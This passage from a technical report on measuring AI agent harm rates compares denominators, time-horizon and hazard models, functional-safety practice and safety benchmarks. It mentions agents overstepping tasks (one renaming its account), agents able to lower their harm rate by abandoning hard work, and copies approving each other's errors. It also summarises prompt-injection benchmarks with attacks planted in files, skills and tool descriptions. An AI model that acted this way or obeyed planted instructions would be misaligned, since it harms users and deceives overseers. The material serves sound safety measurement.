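For this kind of monitoring, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) define the unsafe-action rate in *Beyond Component Testing* as the share of executed or recommended actions that violate safe operating limits or the agent's authorisation. The developer fixes the type of action for each deployment and calculates the rate over a rolling window within the session, typically 10 to 100 steps. If the rate exceeds a threshold, such as 0.02, the case goes to a person and the system needs revalidation.

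Mirto and colleagues give an invented example of an agent that helps to set up an industrial motor drive. It works from settings saved before a firmware update, and 2 of the 25 recommendations in the current window violate the safe limits, a rate of 0.08. The researchers separate the decision to block an action from the estimate of the long-run rate of unsafe actions. The system should immediately stop any action that violates a hard constraint, whatever the rate. For estimating the long-run rate, 2 out of 25 is very little evidence. A 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion, runs from about 0.02 to 0.25. Even this range is too narrow, because it assumes 25 independent trials with the same probability, and successive actions in one session usually violate that assumption. Mirto and colleagues recommend using the rate to spot trends and trigger reviews, alongside a severity-weighted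 rate and a separate count of the most severe events.

The thresholds are examples, and Mirto and colleagues state that they have not calibrated them. Each deployment would have to derive its own thresholds from a hazard analysis, then use replayed or simulated runs to check how often they block good actions and miss bad ones. The window length needs the same care, because in any window shorter than 50 actions a single unsafe action exceeds the 0.02 threshold. In a window of 100 actions by the invoice agent, one wrong payment gives a rate of 0.01 and raises no alarm. If the developer counts only the ten payments in that window, the rate is 0.10, which is above the threshold.

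Somebody also has to use a written set of constraints to decide which actions were unsafe. Language models can do some of this work, but long records make them less accurate. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), models that graded agents' records were less accurate on the longest quarter, and their accuracy fell more when they had to find the first error than when they graded each step.

Other researchers use similar names for different fractions. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, calculates its unsafe-action rate over safety-critical moments only. *CORA* (2026), also on phone agents, gives two harm rates, one over all steps and one over the steps that went ahead. If an agent proposes 1,000 steps, a safeguard blocks 500 of them, and 5 of the rest do harm, the first rate is 0.005 and the second is 0.01. The first rate counts blocked steps as harmless, so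 it includes the safeguard's benefit, while the second measures the risk of only the steps the safeguard allowed.

### Turns

In a turn, a user sends a request and gets a response, so turns are visible to users. The company that runs a chat product or programming assistant can count them directly. Turns suit comparisons between two models that receive the same messages. OpenAI reports rates of unwanted behaviour per 100,000 turns.

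Turns vary greatly in length. In Claude Code, Anthropic measured a median turn of about 45 seconds at the start of 2026, while one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. A rate per turn counts both equally. The length of those extreme turns had nearly doubled in three months, while the median had barely changed. A developer watching only the rate per turn could have missed that the most ambitious users were handing over much longer stretches of work.

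Users and agents can also change the number of turns without changing the work. If the clerk sends all 20 invoices in one message, the invoice agent's log contains 10,000 turns and the rate per turn rises from 0.001 to 0.004. If the agent stops after every invoice to ask whether to continue, and the clerk replies each time, the log contains 200,000 turns and the rate falls to 0.0002. Asking may be good practice, but in this example it lowers the rate without preventing any wrong payments.

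The word "turn" has a second meaning that makes published rates hard to compare. Some researchers, including Vrdoljak and colleagues, use it for each pass of the model through its loop, so one user message can lead to more than a hundred turns. Readers need to know how a turn is defined and preferably how many tasks and tool calls there were. *TRACER* (2026) reports 1,011 turns and 3,037 tool calls for a set of 311 customer-service tasks. Three harm events in that set would be 1 in 104 tasks, 1 in 337 turns or 1 in 1,012 calls. The ratios between these units don't carry over to other work, because the average number of tool calls per task ranged from 2.6 to 40 across *TRACER*'s datasets.

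### Tasks

Vendors determine how many invoices a company receives. The developer can change how many actions an invoice takes, and the clerk can change how many turns it takes, but neither can add invoices to the denominator unless the company receives more bills. A count of tasks is therefore hard to inflate, like a count of kilometres driven. The company using the agent usually has this count already, in its accounts or ticket system, but the model's supplier usually doesn't.

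This protection depends on tasks having a boundary outside the agent. An invoice has one, but "improve the website" could be one task or thirty, depending on who writes the tickets. Tasks also differ in size. In the benchmark by Vrdoljak and colleagues, every task is a single change request, yet the middle half of the reference solutions change between 270 and 808 lines of code. Invoices range from a €40 subscription to a builder's bill with 80 items. As with roads, the remedy is to compare similar cases, for example by using separate rates for known and new suppliers.

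The developer then has to decide how to count unfinished work. Suppose the agent hands 50,000 of the 200,000 invoices back to the clerk. Its 40 wrong payments are 1 in 5,000 assigned invoices but 1 in 3,750 completed ones. An agent can lower its rate per assigned invoice by giving up on more invoices. Dividing by completed invoices prevents this, but an agent can still lower that rate by handing back the difficult ones. The developer should therefore report the share of invoices completed alongside either rate.

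An agent can cause harm that is unrelated to its task. The agent that renamed its account did damage that had nothing to do with finding the code, and an invoice agent could expose a password file while paying every invoice correctly. These events still count in the numerator of a per-task rate, but the number of tasks is then only a rough measure of how much the agent was used, just as kilometres driven are only a rough measure of use for a car that catches fire while parked.

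### Sessions, sub-agents and runs that last for days

An agent that handles twenty invoices in one session can still have text from the first in its context when it reaches the twentieth. Errors within a session are therefore likely to be related, which makes the session a useful unit for measuring how far harm spreads. The company that runs the agent can count sessions from its records of when they start and stop.

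Two figures are needed to describe this spread. *Workerville* (2026), which tests agents under favourable and adverse conditions, reports the share of episodes that were unsafe and the average number of distinct triggering events per unsafe episode. Both rose above the baseline when several adverse conditions were combined. In the invoice log, 40 wrong payments average 0.004 per session whether they occur in 40 sessions or in eight, but the share of sessions with at least one wrong payment is 0.004 in the first case and 0.0008 in the second. The second pattern suggests that a few sessions went badly wrong. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) similarly describes long runs as tending to go either well or catastrophically wrong, with no reliable way yet to predict which.

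Delegation makes sessions hard to count. Suppose the invoice agent starts a sub-agent, a separate copy with its own context, for each of its 20 invoices, and these run in parallel. If the log records each sub-agent as a separate session, 10,000 sessions become 210,000 and the rate per session falls from 0.004 to 0.00019. Anthropic notes that sub-agents also tend to shorten turns, because more work happens at once. A simple rule is to count each run started by a person or a schedule as one session, including everything its sub-agents do.

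Sub-agents can fail together, so 20 of them do not amount to 20 independent trials. If the main agent gives them all the same outdated supplier list, they can make 20 wrong payments within a minute, before anyone could react to the first. Wang and colleagues note that copies of one model tend to share errors, so a second copy may approve the first one's mistake. How agents are connected also matters. In an experiment that Wang and colleagues cite, researchers inserted faults into the messages between agents. A flat arrangement, which preserved an alternative path for the information, still completed 53% of tasks, while chains and hierarchies completed about 3%.

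Sessions can also become too long to count usefully. If the company keeps the invoice agent running for a week at a time and each session covers 100 invoices, the same work makes 2,000 sessions and the rate rises to 0.02. The agent then looks five times as dangerous only because its sessions are longer. Long sessions may also bring real risks, because agents compress older context to make room for new material. *The Horizon Gap* points out that a compression method designed to keep what the task needs may drop a safety rule that hasn't come up for a long time. Measuring whether risk rises during a session requires hazard rates over time, not just a count of sessions. A developer who needs a stable count can cut long runs at a fixed point, such as the end of each working day, and use the same cut for every release.

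### From the risk of an action to the risk of a session

Developers who measure risk per action often need to know the risk of a whole session. If each action does harm with probability q, it is harmless with probability 1 − q. All n actions in a session are then harmless with probability (1 − q)^n, so the probability of at least one harm is

P = 1 − (1 − q)^n.

For the invoice agent, q = 0.00002 and n = 200, which gives P = 0.00399. This is slightly below the 0.004 in the table because the table shows the expected number of wrong payments per session, and a session can have more than one. The gap grows with session length. In a session of 20,000 actions, the expected number is 0.4, and the probability of at least one wrong payment is 0.33.

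The formula assumes that every action carries the same risk and that actions are independent, so one harmful action doesn't change the chance that the next will be harmful. The first assumption fails when the mix of actions changes. For the release that takes 400 actions per session, using the old q with the new n gives P = 0.00797, twice the true value, because the extra actions were page views. If a release replaced page views with payments, the formula would underestimate P.

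Errors are not independent when an early one makes later ones more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested this with a simple task. In each turn, a model received a word, had to find its number in a supplied list, and had to add that number to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, beyond any loss caused by the length of the history alone. Models that reason before answering did not have this problem. Agents now mostly run on such models, so this mechanism probably matters less than it did in 2025.

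A wrong account number in an agent's notes can mislead even a model that reasons well. Wang and colleagues used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The error typically entered 18% of the way through the run and became apparent much later. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Because the sample contains only failures, it cannot show how often agents catch such errors in time.

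The direction of the resulting bias depends on whether q is measured in short or full sessions. Short tests understate the risk of long sessions because they end before many errors can build up in the agent's notes. If the developer tests the agent in sessions of two invoices and measures q = 0.00001, the formula gives 0.002 for a full session, half the true figure. If q is measured in full sessions, the formula gives the correct expected number of wrong payments but overstates the share of sessions affected. When the 40 wrong payments fall in eight sessions, it gives a share of 0.004 instead of 0.0008.

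The formula overestimates session risk if q includes errors that the agent later corrects. Suppose the invoice agent selects a wrong payee 200 times and corrects 160 of these errors before sending any money. The error rate is 0.0001 per action, and the formula gives a session risk of 0.0198, about five times the true rate of wrong payments per session. The developer can avoid this bias by counting only wrong payments that leave the account, but then has fewer events from which to estimate q.

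Assuming that failures are independent can lead to a large underestimate of how often agents complete long chains of jobs. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on jobs that use web services, first singly and then in chains of up to 20. GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of the single jobs. If failures were independent, it would complete 0.949^20, or 35%, of the 20-job chains, but it completed 72.7%. Across 19 models, after excluding two chains that no model completed, the prediction was 41.4% and the observed rate was 74.4%. For chains of two jobs, the prediction was almost exactly right.

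Part of this gap is an artefact of grading. A chain's grade depended on its final job and the earlier results that job needed, so some earlier mistakes did not affect it. Wan and colleagues also suggest that ability is correlated within a run, as models that handle the early jobs tend to handle the later ones. A failed chain does not necessarily mean harm. In 77% of the failed runs on the remaining chains, the agent left the system in the correct final state and only gave a wrong or incomplete answer at the end, much as an invoice agent might pay the right supplier but report the payment incorrectly. Two chains produced nearly all of these cases.

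Wang and colleagues model error and recovery with three states: clean, contaminated and irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability 0.03. A contaminated run fails irreversibly with probability b = 0.05 and recovers with probability r. About 10% of runs survive 100 steps without recovery, compared with about 60% when r = 0.25. The probability that a contaminated run fails before it recovers is b/(b + r), which is 1 when r = 0 and 1/6 when r = 0.25. The parameters are illustrative, but the model shows that two agents with the same rate of new errors can do very different amounts of harm.

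For this reason, measuring session risk in full-length sessions is better than calculating it from single actions. The formula is still useful for comparison, because a large gap between its result and the observed share shows dependence.

### Which unit for which purpose

Measured against the properties that make kilometres usable, the four units for agents compare as follows:

| Unit | Who can usually count it | Hard to inflate? | Follows the opportunity for harm? | Human counterpart? |
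|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Developer and model provider | No | Only within one type of action | Almost none |
| Turn | Company running the product | No, it depends on how people split requests | Weakly | Sometimes, such as a customer enquiry |
| Task | Company using the agent | Yes, if outsiders set the number | Fairly well among similar tasks | Often |
| Session | Company running the agent | No, restarts and sub-agents change it | Only at similar lengths | Loosely, a work shift |

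Actions suit alarms and debugging, where the developer controls the harness and needs a signal within minutes. Turns suit tests in which two models answer the same messages. Sessions show whether harm is scattered or concentrated. The task is the best of the four units for an acceptance criterion, at least where someone outside the development team defines the pieces of work.

The task is also the unit most likely to have a human counterpart, because employers already assign and check work in tasks. An accounts department knows how many invoices its clerks paid last year, and auditors can check those payments for errors using the same definition of a wrong payment that they apply to the agent. Nobody counts a clerk's actions, and it is unclear what would qualify as one. A clerk who recognises a supplier's letterhead, for example, has done something that might take the agent three tool calls.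 Shifts are easier to count, but they are a poor match for sessions because a clerk remembers yesterday's disputed bill, while an agent may start each session with an empty context.

The developer of the invoice agent could therefore set its criterion as a number of wrong payments per 100,000 invoices (currently 20) and publish the numbers of sessions, turns and actions with it. Readers need these counts to compare rates with different denominators. For example, the survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) defines policy violations per run but human interventions per step, so readers can compare the two only if they know how many steps a run contains. The counts would also show if a release took twice as many actions per invoice, in which case the developer would need to reset any alarm based on a rate per action.

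## Hours as a unit of exposure

Counting invoices gives a €40 subscription and a builder's bill with 80 items equal exposure. Hours might be a better unit, because a longer job usually has more chances to go wrong. Engineers use hours for machines that run steadily, such as a cooling pump, which turns at about the same speed all day, so its bearings wear at about the same rate. Aviation also sets its targets for catastrophic failures per flight hour. But aircraft mechanics count flights as well, because pressurising the cabin strains the fuselage once per flight, however long the flight lasts.

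### Three durations for one job

The duration of an agent's work can be measured in at least three ways. Suppose each of the invoice agent's 10,000 sessions lasts 15 minutes and four copies of the model work in parallel throughout. The sessions add up to 2,500 hours of clock time. Computing time, the total running time of all the copies, is 10,000 hours. Human-equivalent time is the time a person would need for the same work. If a clerk would need six minutes per invoice, the human-equivalent time for the 200,000 invoices is 20,000 hours.

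| Measure of time | Hours | Wrong payments per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Clock time | 2,500 | 16 |
| Computing time | 10,000 | 4 |
| Human-equivalent time | 20,000 | 2 |

If the model's supplier installs chips that run it twice as fast, the first two rates double to 32 and 8, although the agent makes the same payments. An agent that waits overnight for an approval adds clock hours in which it can do no harm. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, but METR doesn't publish exact running times because they depend so much on the supplier and the setup.

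Human-equivalent time doesn't change with the hardware. It is a count of tasks weighted by how long each would take a person, so it is as hard to inflate as a count of invoices, but it gives a builder's bill more weight than a subscription invoice. It is difficult to measure because somebody has to time people doing the work.

### METR's time horizon

METR has timed people on many tasks, though it did so to measure what agents can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the method. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long people take to complete tasks on which the agent has a 50% success rate.

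To find it, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. The agent then attempts each task, usually six times. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t,

where p is the agent's chance of success and t is the human time. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). The slope β describes how quickly success declines. Each time the task doubles in length, the odds of success shrink by a factor of e^β.

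An agent with a ten-hour horizon may need only two hours for a task that takes a person ten, so the horizon doesn't mean that the agent can run unattended for ten hours. METR doesn't count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could divide them up. The problems still add up to 1,000 human-equivalent hours of exposure, but a harm rate measured on them would be weak evidence about the risk in a task that takes a person a week.

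### The half-life model

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for the shape of these results in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. Suppose an agent that has not yet failed has the same chance λ of failing in each further minute of human task time. This chance is the hazard rate, and the probability of getting through a task of t minutes is S(t) = e^(−λt). The half-life h is the task length at which this probability is one half, so h = ln 2 / λ and

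S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

The half-life is the same as METR's 50% horizon. An agent with a half-life of ten hours has a hazard rate of about 0.12% per minute. The task length at which it succeeds with probability p is t = h × log₂(1/p), where h is the half-life. For 90% success, this is 0.152 × 10 hours, or 91 minutes. For 99%, it is 0.0145 × 10 hours, or just under nine minutes, which is about a seventieth of the half-life.

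Ord reasons that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and failing any one fails the whole task. Doubling the length then squares the probability of success, so the same agent would complete 25% of twenty-hour tasks. The model also predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original data, the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. The human results fit the model less well. People completed about half of the tasks that were 1.5 hours long, so a constant hazard implies about 6% success at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%.

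### A hazard that changes with task length

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard. The reason was an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last. It can be written as

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k).

The shape parameter k determines how the hazard changes as a task goes on. The hazard is constant when k = 1, as in the half-life model. It falls when k is below 1 and rises when k is above 1, as it does for a worn machine part. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model and clustered around 0.6. Newer models had a lower hazard throughout, but k hardly changed. The estimate for people was 0.37, so a person with the same 50% horizon as an agent would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

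GPT-5 offers a rough check. The forum user tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform* that its horizons were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.18, which is well below the half-life model's 0.32 and corresponds to a k of about 0.67.

METR's own curve also has two parameters and is a third candidate. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, the three curves give these task lengths:

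| Required success | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | METR's curve, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 h | 10 h | 10 h |
| 90% | 91 min | 26 min | 47 min |
| 99% | 8.7 min | 31 s | 3 min |
| 99.9% | 52 s | 0.7 s | 12 s |

The slope of 0.6 is roughly the average for METR's original tasks, according to its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). With these values, the 99% horizons from the Weibull curve and METR's curve differ sixfold. Ord reports a twentyfold difference at that level between Hamilton's fitted curves and calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

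The data cannot settle whether METR's curve or the Weibull is correct because the two nearly coincide where the data are most informative. In the example, they predict 63% and 65% success on five-hour tasks, and both predict 35% on twenty-hour tasks. Ord reports that METR's curve fits slightly better overall, but he slightly favours the Weibull because he considers it more plausible apart from the data.

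Very short tasks could distinguish the Weibull curve from METR's. On a one-minute task, the Weibull curve predicts failure 1.5% of the time and METR's curve 0.4%, so 1,000 independent runs would produce about 15 failures or about 4. Repeating a few tasks many times would not provide enough independent runs. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that 83% of sets of repeated runs by one AI on one task had the same result every time, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. A tester would therefore need hundreds of different one-minute tasks, almost all free of errors. If one task in a hundred had a faulty grader that rejected every answer, those tasks would add more failures than METR's curve predicts in total. METR gives similar reasons for not publishing a 99% horizon.

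A k below 1 also does not prove that an agent becomes more reliable as it works. METR's public data record whether each run succeeded and how long the task takes a person, but not when a failed run went wrong. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can also produce a k below 1. Suppose half the tasks have a constant hazard with a half-life of one hour, and the other half have a constant hazard with a half-life of ten hours. The average hazard still falls from 0.38 per hour at the start to 0.07 after ten hours, because by then almost all the surviving runs are on the easier tasks. METR's results suggest that such mixing is common. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A developer therefore can't use Hamilton's estimates to argue that an agent's fourth hour is safer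 than its first.

### The latest horizons and their limits

Horizons have grown quickly since Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes in early 2025, when METR estimated that they doubled every seven months. A year later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the model could already do nearly every task in the test suite. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

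METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), added much longer tasks and work that depends on judgement. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that time horizons double every 3.6 months. Progress has been slower on work that depends on judgement. Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

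The human times are uncertain too. In the earlier suite of 228 tasks that Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed, experts supplied 29% of the times because there were too few valid human attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that affects all models alike has little effect on the trend, but it can change whether an agent meets an acceptance criterion. If invoices take clerks 2.3 times as long as the developer assumed, the true rate of wrong payments per human-equivalent hour is less than half the published rate.

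Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI models. A 30-minute task adds fifteen times as much exposure as a 2-minute task but has about the same chance of failure, so an agent would fail about fifteen times as often per human-equivalent hour on the 2-minute tasks. METR considers the horizon meaningless for a set of tasks if β is below 0.25 for most models, meaning that doubling the task length raises the odds of failure by less than 28%. A developer could run the same check on harm before choosing human hours as a denominator, by testing whether invoices that take clerks longer also lead to more wrong payments.

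The suite's tasks are also tidier than most office work because they are self-contained and nearly all those behind the published horizons have automatic scoring. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from the same models' benchmark scores. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the real-work horizons at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. Part of the gap could come from requests that nobody could have fulfilled, an objection Naam discusses. Even if such requests explain much of the gap, an hour of benchmark work is a poor substitute for an hour of work in an accounts department.

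### Failing to finish and doing harm

All three curves describe an agent's failure to finish its task, not the harm it does. An agent can finish its task and still do harm, as the correct but unsafe ShellBench attempts suggest, and it can fail without doing harm.

An agent's failure rate and harm rate can change almost independently. Suppose an agent with a ten-hour half-life attempts 1,000 one-hour tasks, finishing 933 and failing 67. If harm occurs in 1% of the finished tasks and 5% of the failed ones, about 12.7 tasks involve harm. A new release with a twenty-hour half-life finishes 966 and fails 34. If the two harm percentages stay the same, about 11.4 tasks involve harm, so the failure rate falls by about half but the harm rate falls by only about 10%. If the new release also took riskier shortcuts in the tasks it finished, harm would rise.

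To fit a hazard rate for harm, a developer would need to record when each harm event happened within its run and how long every run lasted, including runs that ended without harm, because those supply most of the exposure. Suppose 10,000 runs all last at least an hour and 3,000 of them continue through a second hour. If reviewers find 20 harm events in the first hour and 12 in the second, the rate per hour of running doubles from 0.002 to 0.004, even though the number of events falls. Although a task can fail only once, an agent can do harm more than once in a run, so the records must continue after the first harm event.

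Measuring exposure in human-equivalent time makes it harder to locate when an error occurred. A reviewer who finds an error on the twelfth of 20 invoices can place it a little over an hour into the clerk's work. A programming task has no such markers, and nobody knows which minute of a person's day corresponds to the agent's 90th tool call.

The precision of the estimate of k also depends on the number of events. If harm is rare, events are independent and all runs are equally long, the standard error of k is roughly k divided by the square root of the number of events. With ten events, an estimate of 0.6 would have a 95% range from about 0.2 to almost 1, so the developer could barely rule out a constant hazard. With 40 events, the range would be about 0.4 to 0.8. The runs should also involve similar work, because a mixture of easy and hard jobs could again look like a falling hazard.

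### Continuous operation and bursts

Clock hours suit an agent that runs continuously at a pace set by the outside world. For example, an agent might check the temperature readings in a refrigerated warehouse every minute and adjust the cooling. Faster chips would not bring more readings, so the agent would make the same number of decisions per hour after an upgrade. If 100 such agents run for a year, they accumulate 876,000 hours, and four spoiled consignments in that time would be a rate of 4.6 per million hours. The developer should still compare the rates in summer and winter, and in busy and quiet weeks, because the risk per hour can vary even when the number of decisions per hour does not.

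Clock hours are a poor unit for work that comes in bursts, because the error rate depends on whether idle time is counted. Suppose the invoice agent is switched on for all 720 hours of a month but pays 2,000 invoices in a single half-hour at the end. At its usual rate of one wrong payment per 5,000 invoices, it would make 0.4 wrong payments on average. That is one every 1,800 hours if all the time it is switched on counts, or one every 75 minutes if only the half-hour of work counts. The rates per invoice and per human-equivalent hour are the same either way, at one wrong payment per 5,000 invoices and one per 500 human-equivalent hours.

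For bursts, clock time is more useful for planning supervision. If a reviewer takes ten minutes to respond to an alarm, an agent working at that speed will make almost 670 more payments before the reviewer stops it.

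## Counting only the occasions on which harm was possible

Counting actions gives reading a public web page the same weight as deleting a database. Counting invoices or hours has a milder form of this weakness, since a familiar supplier's monthly bill gives the agent far less opportunity to go wrong than a bill with new bank details. A developer can reduce the problem by counting demands, the occasions on which the agent must behave correctly to avoid harm. Anthropic did a rough version of this when it limited its incident review to runs that could have reached the internet.

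### Rates per demand in functional safety

A fault in protective equipment can go a long time without consequences. A shutdown system on a chemical plant may wait for years before the pressure rises and it has to close a valve. If the valve has jammed in the meantime, the fault harms nobody until then. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety functions that depend on electrical or electronic systems, therefore limits the probability that such a function fails dangerously when it is needed.

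Other safety functions work all the time. Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?* gives the examples of burner control in a furnace and fly-by-wire control in an aircraft. A dangerous failure of such a function can lead straight to an accident, so the standard limits the number of dangerous failures per hour. As Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, explain, the boundary lies at one demand per year, and functions that face more frequent demands also get an hourly limit. The standard has four safety integrity levels, which Intertek (2026), a testing company, lists for both cases:

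| Safety integrity level | Low demand: dangerous failures per demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

To meet a level, a function must fail less often than the upper end of that level's band. No developer may claim better than the lower end of level 4, which is one failure in 100,000 demands or one in a billion hours. The two columns roughly agree for a function that faces one demand a year. If it fails on 1 demand in 100, the limit for level 2, it fails about once a century, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour, which is close to the hourly limit for the same level.

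Lundteigen and Rausand calculate how often accidents happen by multiplying the probability of failure on demand by the demand rate. If the pressure in a plant rises dangerously every five years and the shutdown system fails on 1 demand in 200, the plant has an accident about once in 1,000 years. If the operators run the plant harder and the pressure rises dangerously every two years, it has an accident about once in 400 years, even with the same shutdown system.

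An agent's error rate per demand can't go directly into the table, because the standard's low-demand measure is the average share of time a function is unable to respond. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* notes that software which restarts between demands is always able to respond, so it would score zero even if it responded wrongly. The invoice agent also differs from a shutdown system because it creates the hazard. A separate check that holds every payment to a changed account until someone phones the supplier is closer to a safety function. The multiplication is the part of the method that transfers to agents.

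### One agent in three companies

The overall rate of harm is the sum, over all types of situation, of how often the situation occurs and how likely harm is when it does:

r = Σ fᵢhᵢ,

where fᵢ is the share of tasks that present situation i and hᵢ is the chance of harm in it. TNO's sum over traffic scenarios has the same form, except that here every task has to fall into exactly one situation type.

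The invoice agent makes 20 wrong payments per 100,000 invoices. In the invented breakdown below, most of them come from the 1% of invoices that ask for a change of bank details. The other two columns change only how common each situation is, and keep the agent's chance of error in each one the same.

| Situation | Chance of a wrong payment | Original company | After a merger | Quiet company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
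| Known supplier, same bank details | 0.005% | 90% | 80% | 95% |
| New supplier | 0.05% | 9% | 15% | 4.9% |
| Known supplier, new bank details | 1.1% | 1% | 5% | 0.1% |
| **Wrong payments per 100,000 invoices** | | **20** | **66.5** | **8.3** |

This agent meets an acceptance criterion of one wrong payment per 10,000 invoices in the quiet company but fails it in the other two. The mix can also hide an improvement. If a new release halved every chance of error but went to the merged company, it would make about 33 wrong payments per 100,000 invoices. A manager who compared this with the old figure of 20 would conclude that the release was worse.

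The shares fᵢ form the operational profile, the relative frequencies of the kinds of situation that arise when a system is in use. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) traces the term to work by Musa in 1993 and applies the idea to image recognition. The profile matters for conventional software too, because a program may fail every time on a particular input, but users see the failure only as often as that input occurs.

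*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates the effect with a classic study of nine large IBM products. About a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures per year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. A developer who counted repaired faults would wrongly rank the first improvement higher.

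Language models can show equally large differences between situations. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested agents that read hazard statements from a chemicals database, treating each substance as one demand. A small model made no errors in 20 runs on substances with a single hazard statement, but it failed in 30 of 70 runs on substances with several. The team assumed that 20% of demands involve a single statement and 80% involve several, which gives an overall failure rate of about 34%. With the shares reversed, it would be about 9%. The 70 runs covered only seven substances, ten times each, so the failure rate for substances with several statements is uncertain.

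### Two benchmarks that measure the conditional part

Safety benchmarks mostly estimate hᵢ, the chance of harm once a hazard is present. *AGENTS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026) uses 328 cases built from 76 office tasks. In each case, a simulated attacker puts harmful content in one place, such as the user's message, an uploaded file, a web page or a tool description. The team ran every case once on each of 20 combinations of model and harness. Of the 6,560 runs, 4,461 (68.0%) triggered a predefined unsafe signal.

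Some agents may have stayed safe only because they never opened the poisoned file. Zhou and colleagues therefore also report a conditional rate of 75.75%, which excludes inconclusive runs, as well as safe runs with no record of either contact with the attack or an explicit defence. The published percentages imply that about 670 runs are excluded, including about 540 safe runs without confirmed contact.

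Contact means, for example, that the log records the agent opening the file or retrieving the page. Unsafe runs count even without such a record, but safe runs count only if they have one or the agent explicitly defended itself, so gaps in the logs raise the conditional rate. The rate is also an average over the benchmark's mix of attacks. For covertly embedded instructions, it was 98.66% when they came in external skills (add-on packages of instructions and scripts) and 46.53% when they came through tool services. A benchmark with fewer skill cases would probably have produced a lower rate for the same agents.

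*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) studied risks that arise in ordinary work without an attacker. The researchers took 157 records of agents at work, cut them off at safety-critical points, and created variations, for a total of 1,249 items. Each of 20 models then had to produce the next thought and action. Where possible, the researchers wrote two versions of a scenario with the same goal. In one, the agent can do what the user asked without causing the harm. In the other, every way of fulfilling the request causes it, so a safe agent has to ask, refuse or propose something else. For example, if a clerk tells an agent to send a customer a price list, the agent can do so safely when the list leaves out other customers' prices, but not when the clerk insists on a file that includes them.

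The frontier models in the test acted unsafely in 26.8% to 40.0% of items without a safe path and 5.4% to 7.4% of items with one. These models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, have since been superseded. All 20 models tested did worse without a safe path, and the difference remained when Shang and colleagues compared only the 408 matched pairs. The exact rates are less certain than the difference, because a panel of models judged safety and a similar panel agreed with human annotators on only 66 of 84 sample actions.

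These percentages don't measure how often an agent acts unsafely in ordinary use, because the researchers put a hazard into every case. If a model acts unsafely in 30% of risky decisions without a safe path and 6% of those with one, an even mix of the two kinds gives an overall rate of 18% per risky decision. If only one risky decision in 50 lacked a safe path, the rate would be about 6.5%. At that rate, the agent would act unsafely on about 65 invoices per 100,000 if one invoice in 100 involved a risky decision, and on fewer than one if one in 10,000 did. The benchmark doesn't estimate how often risky decisions come up.

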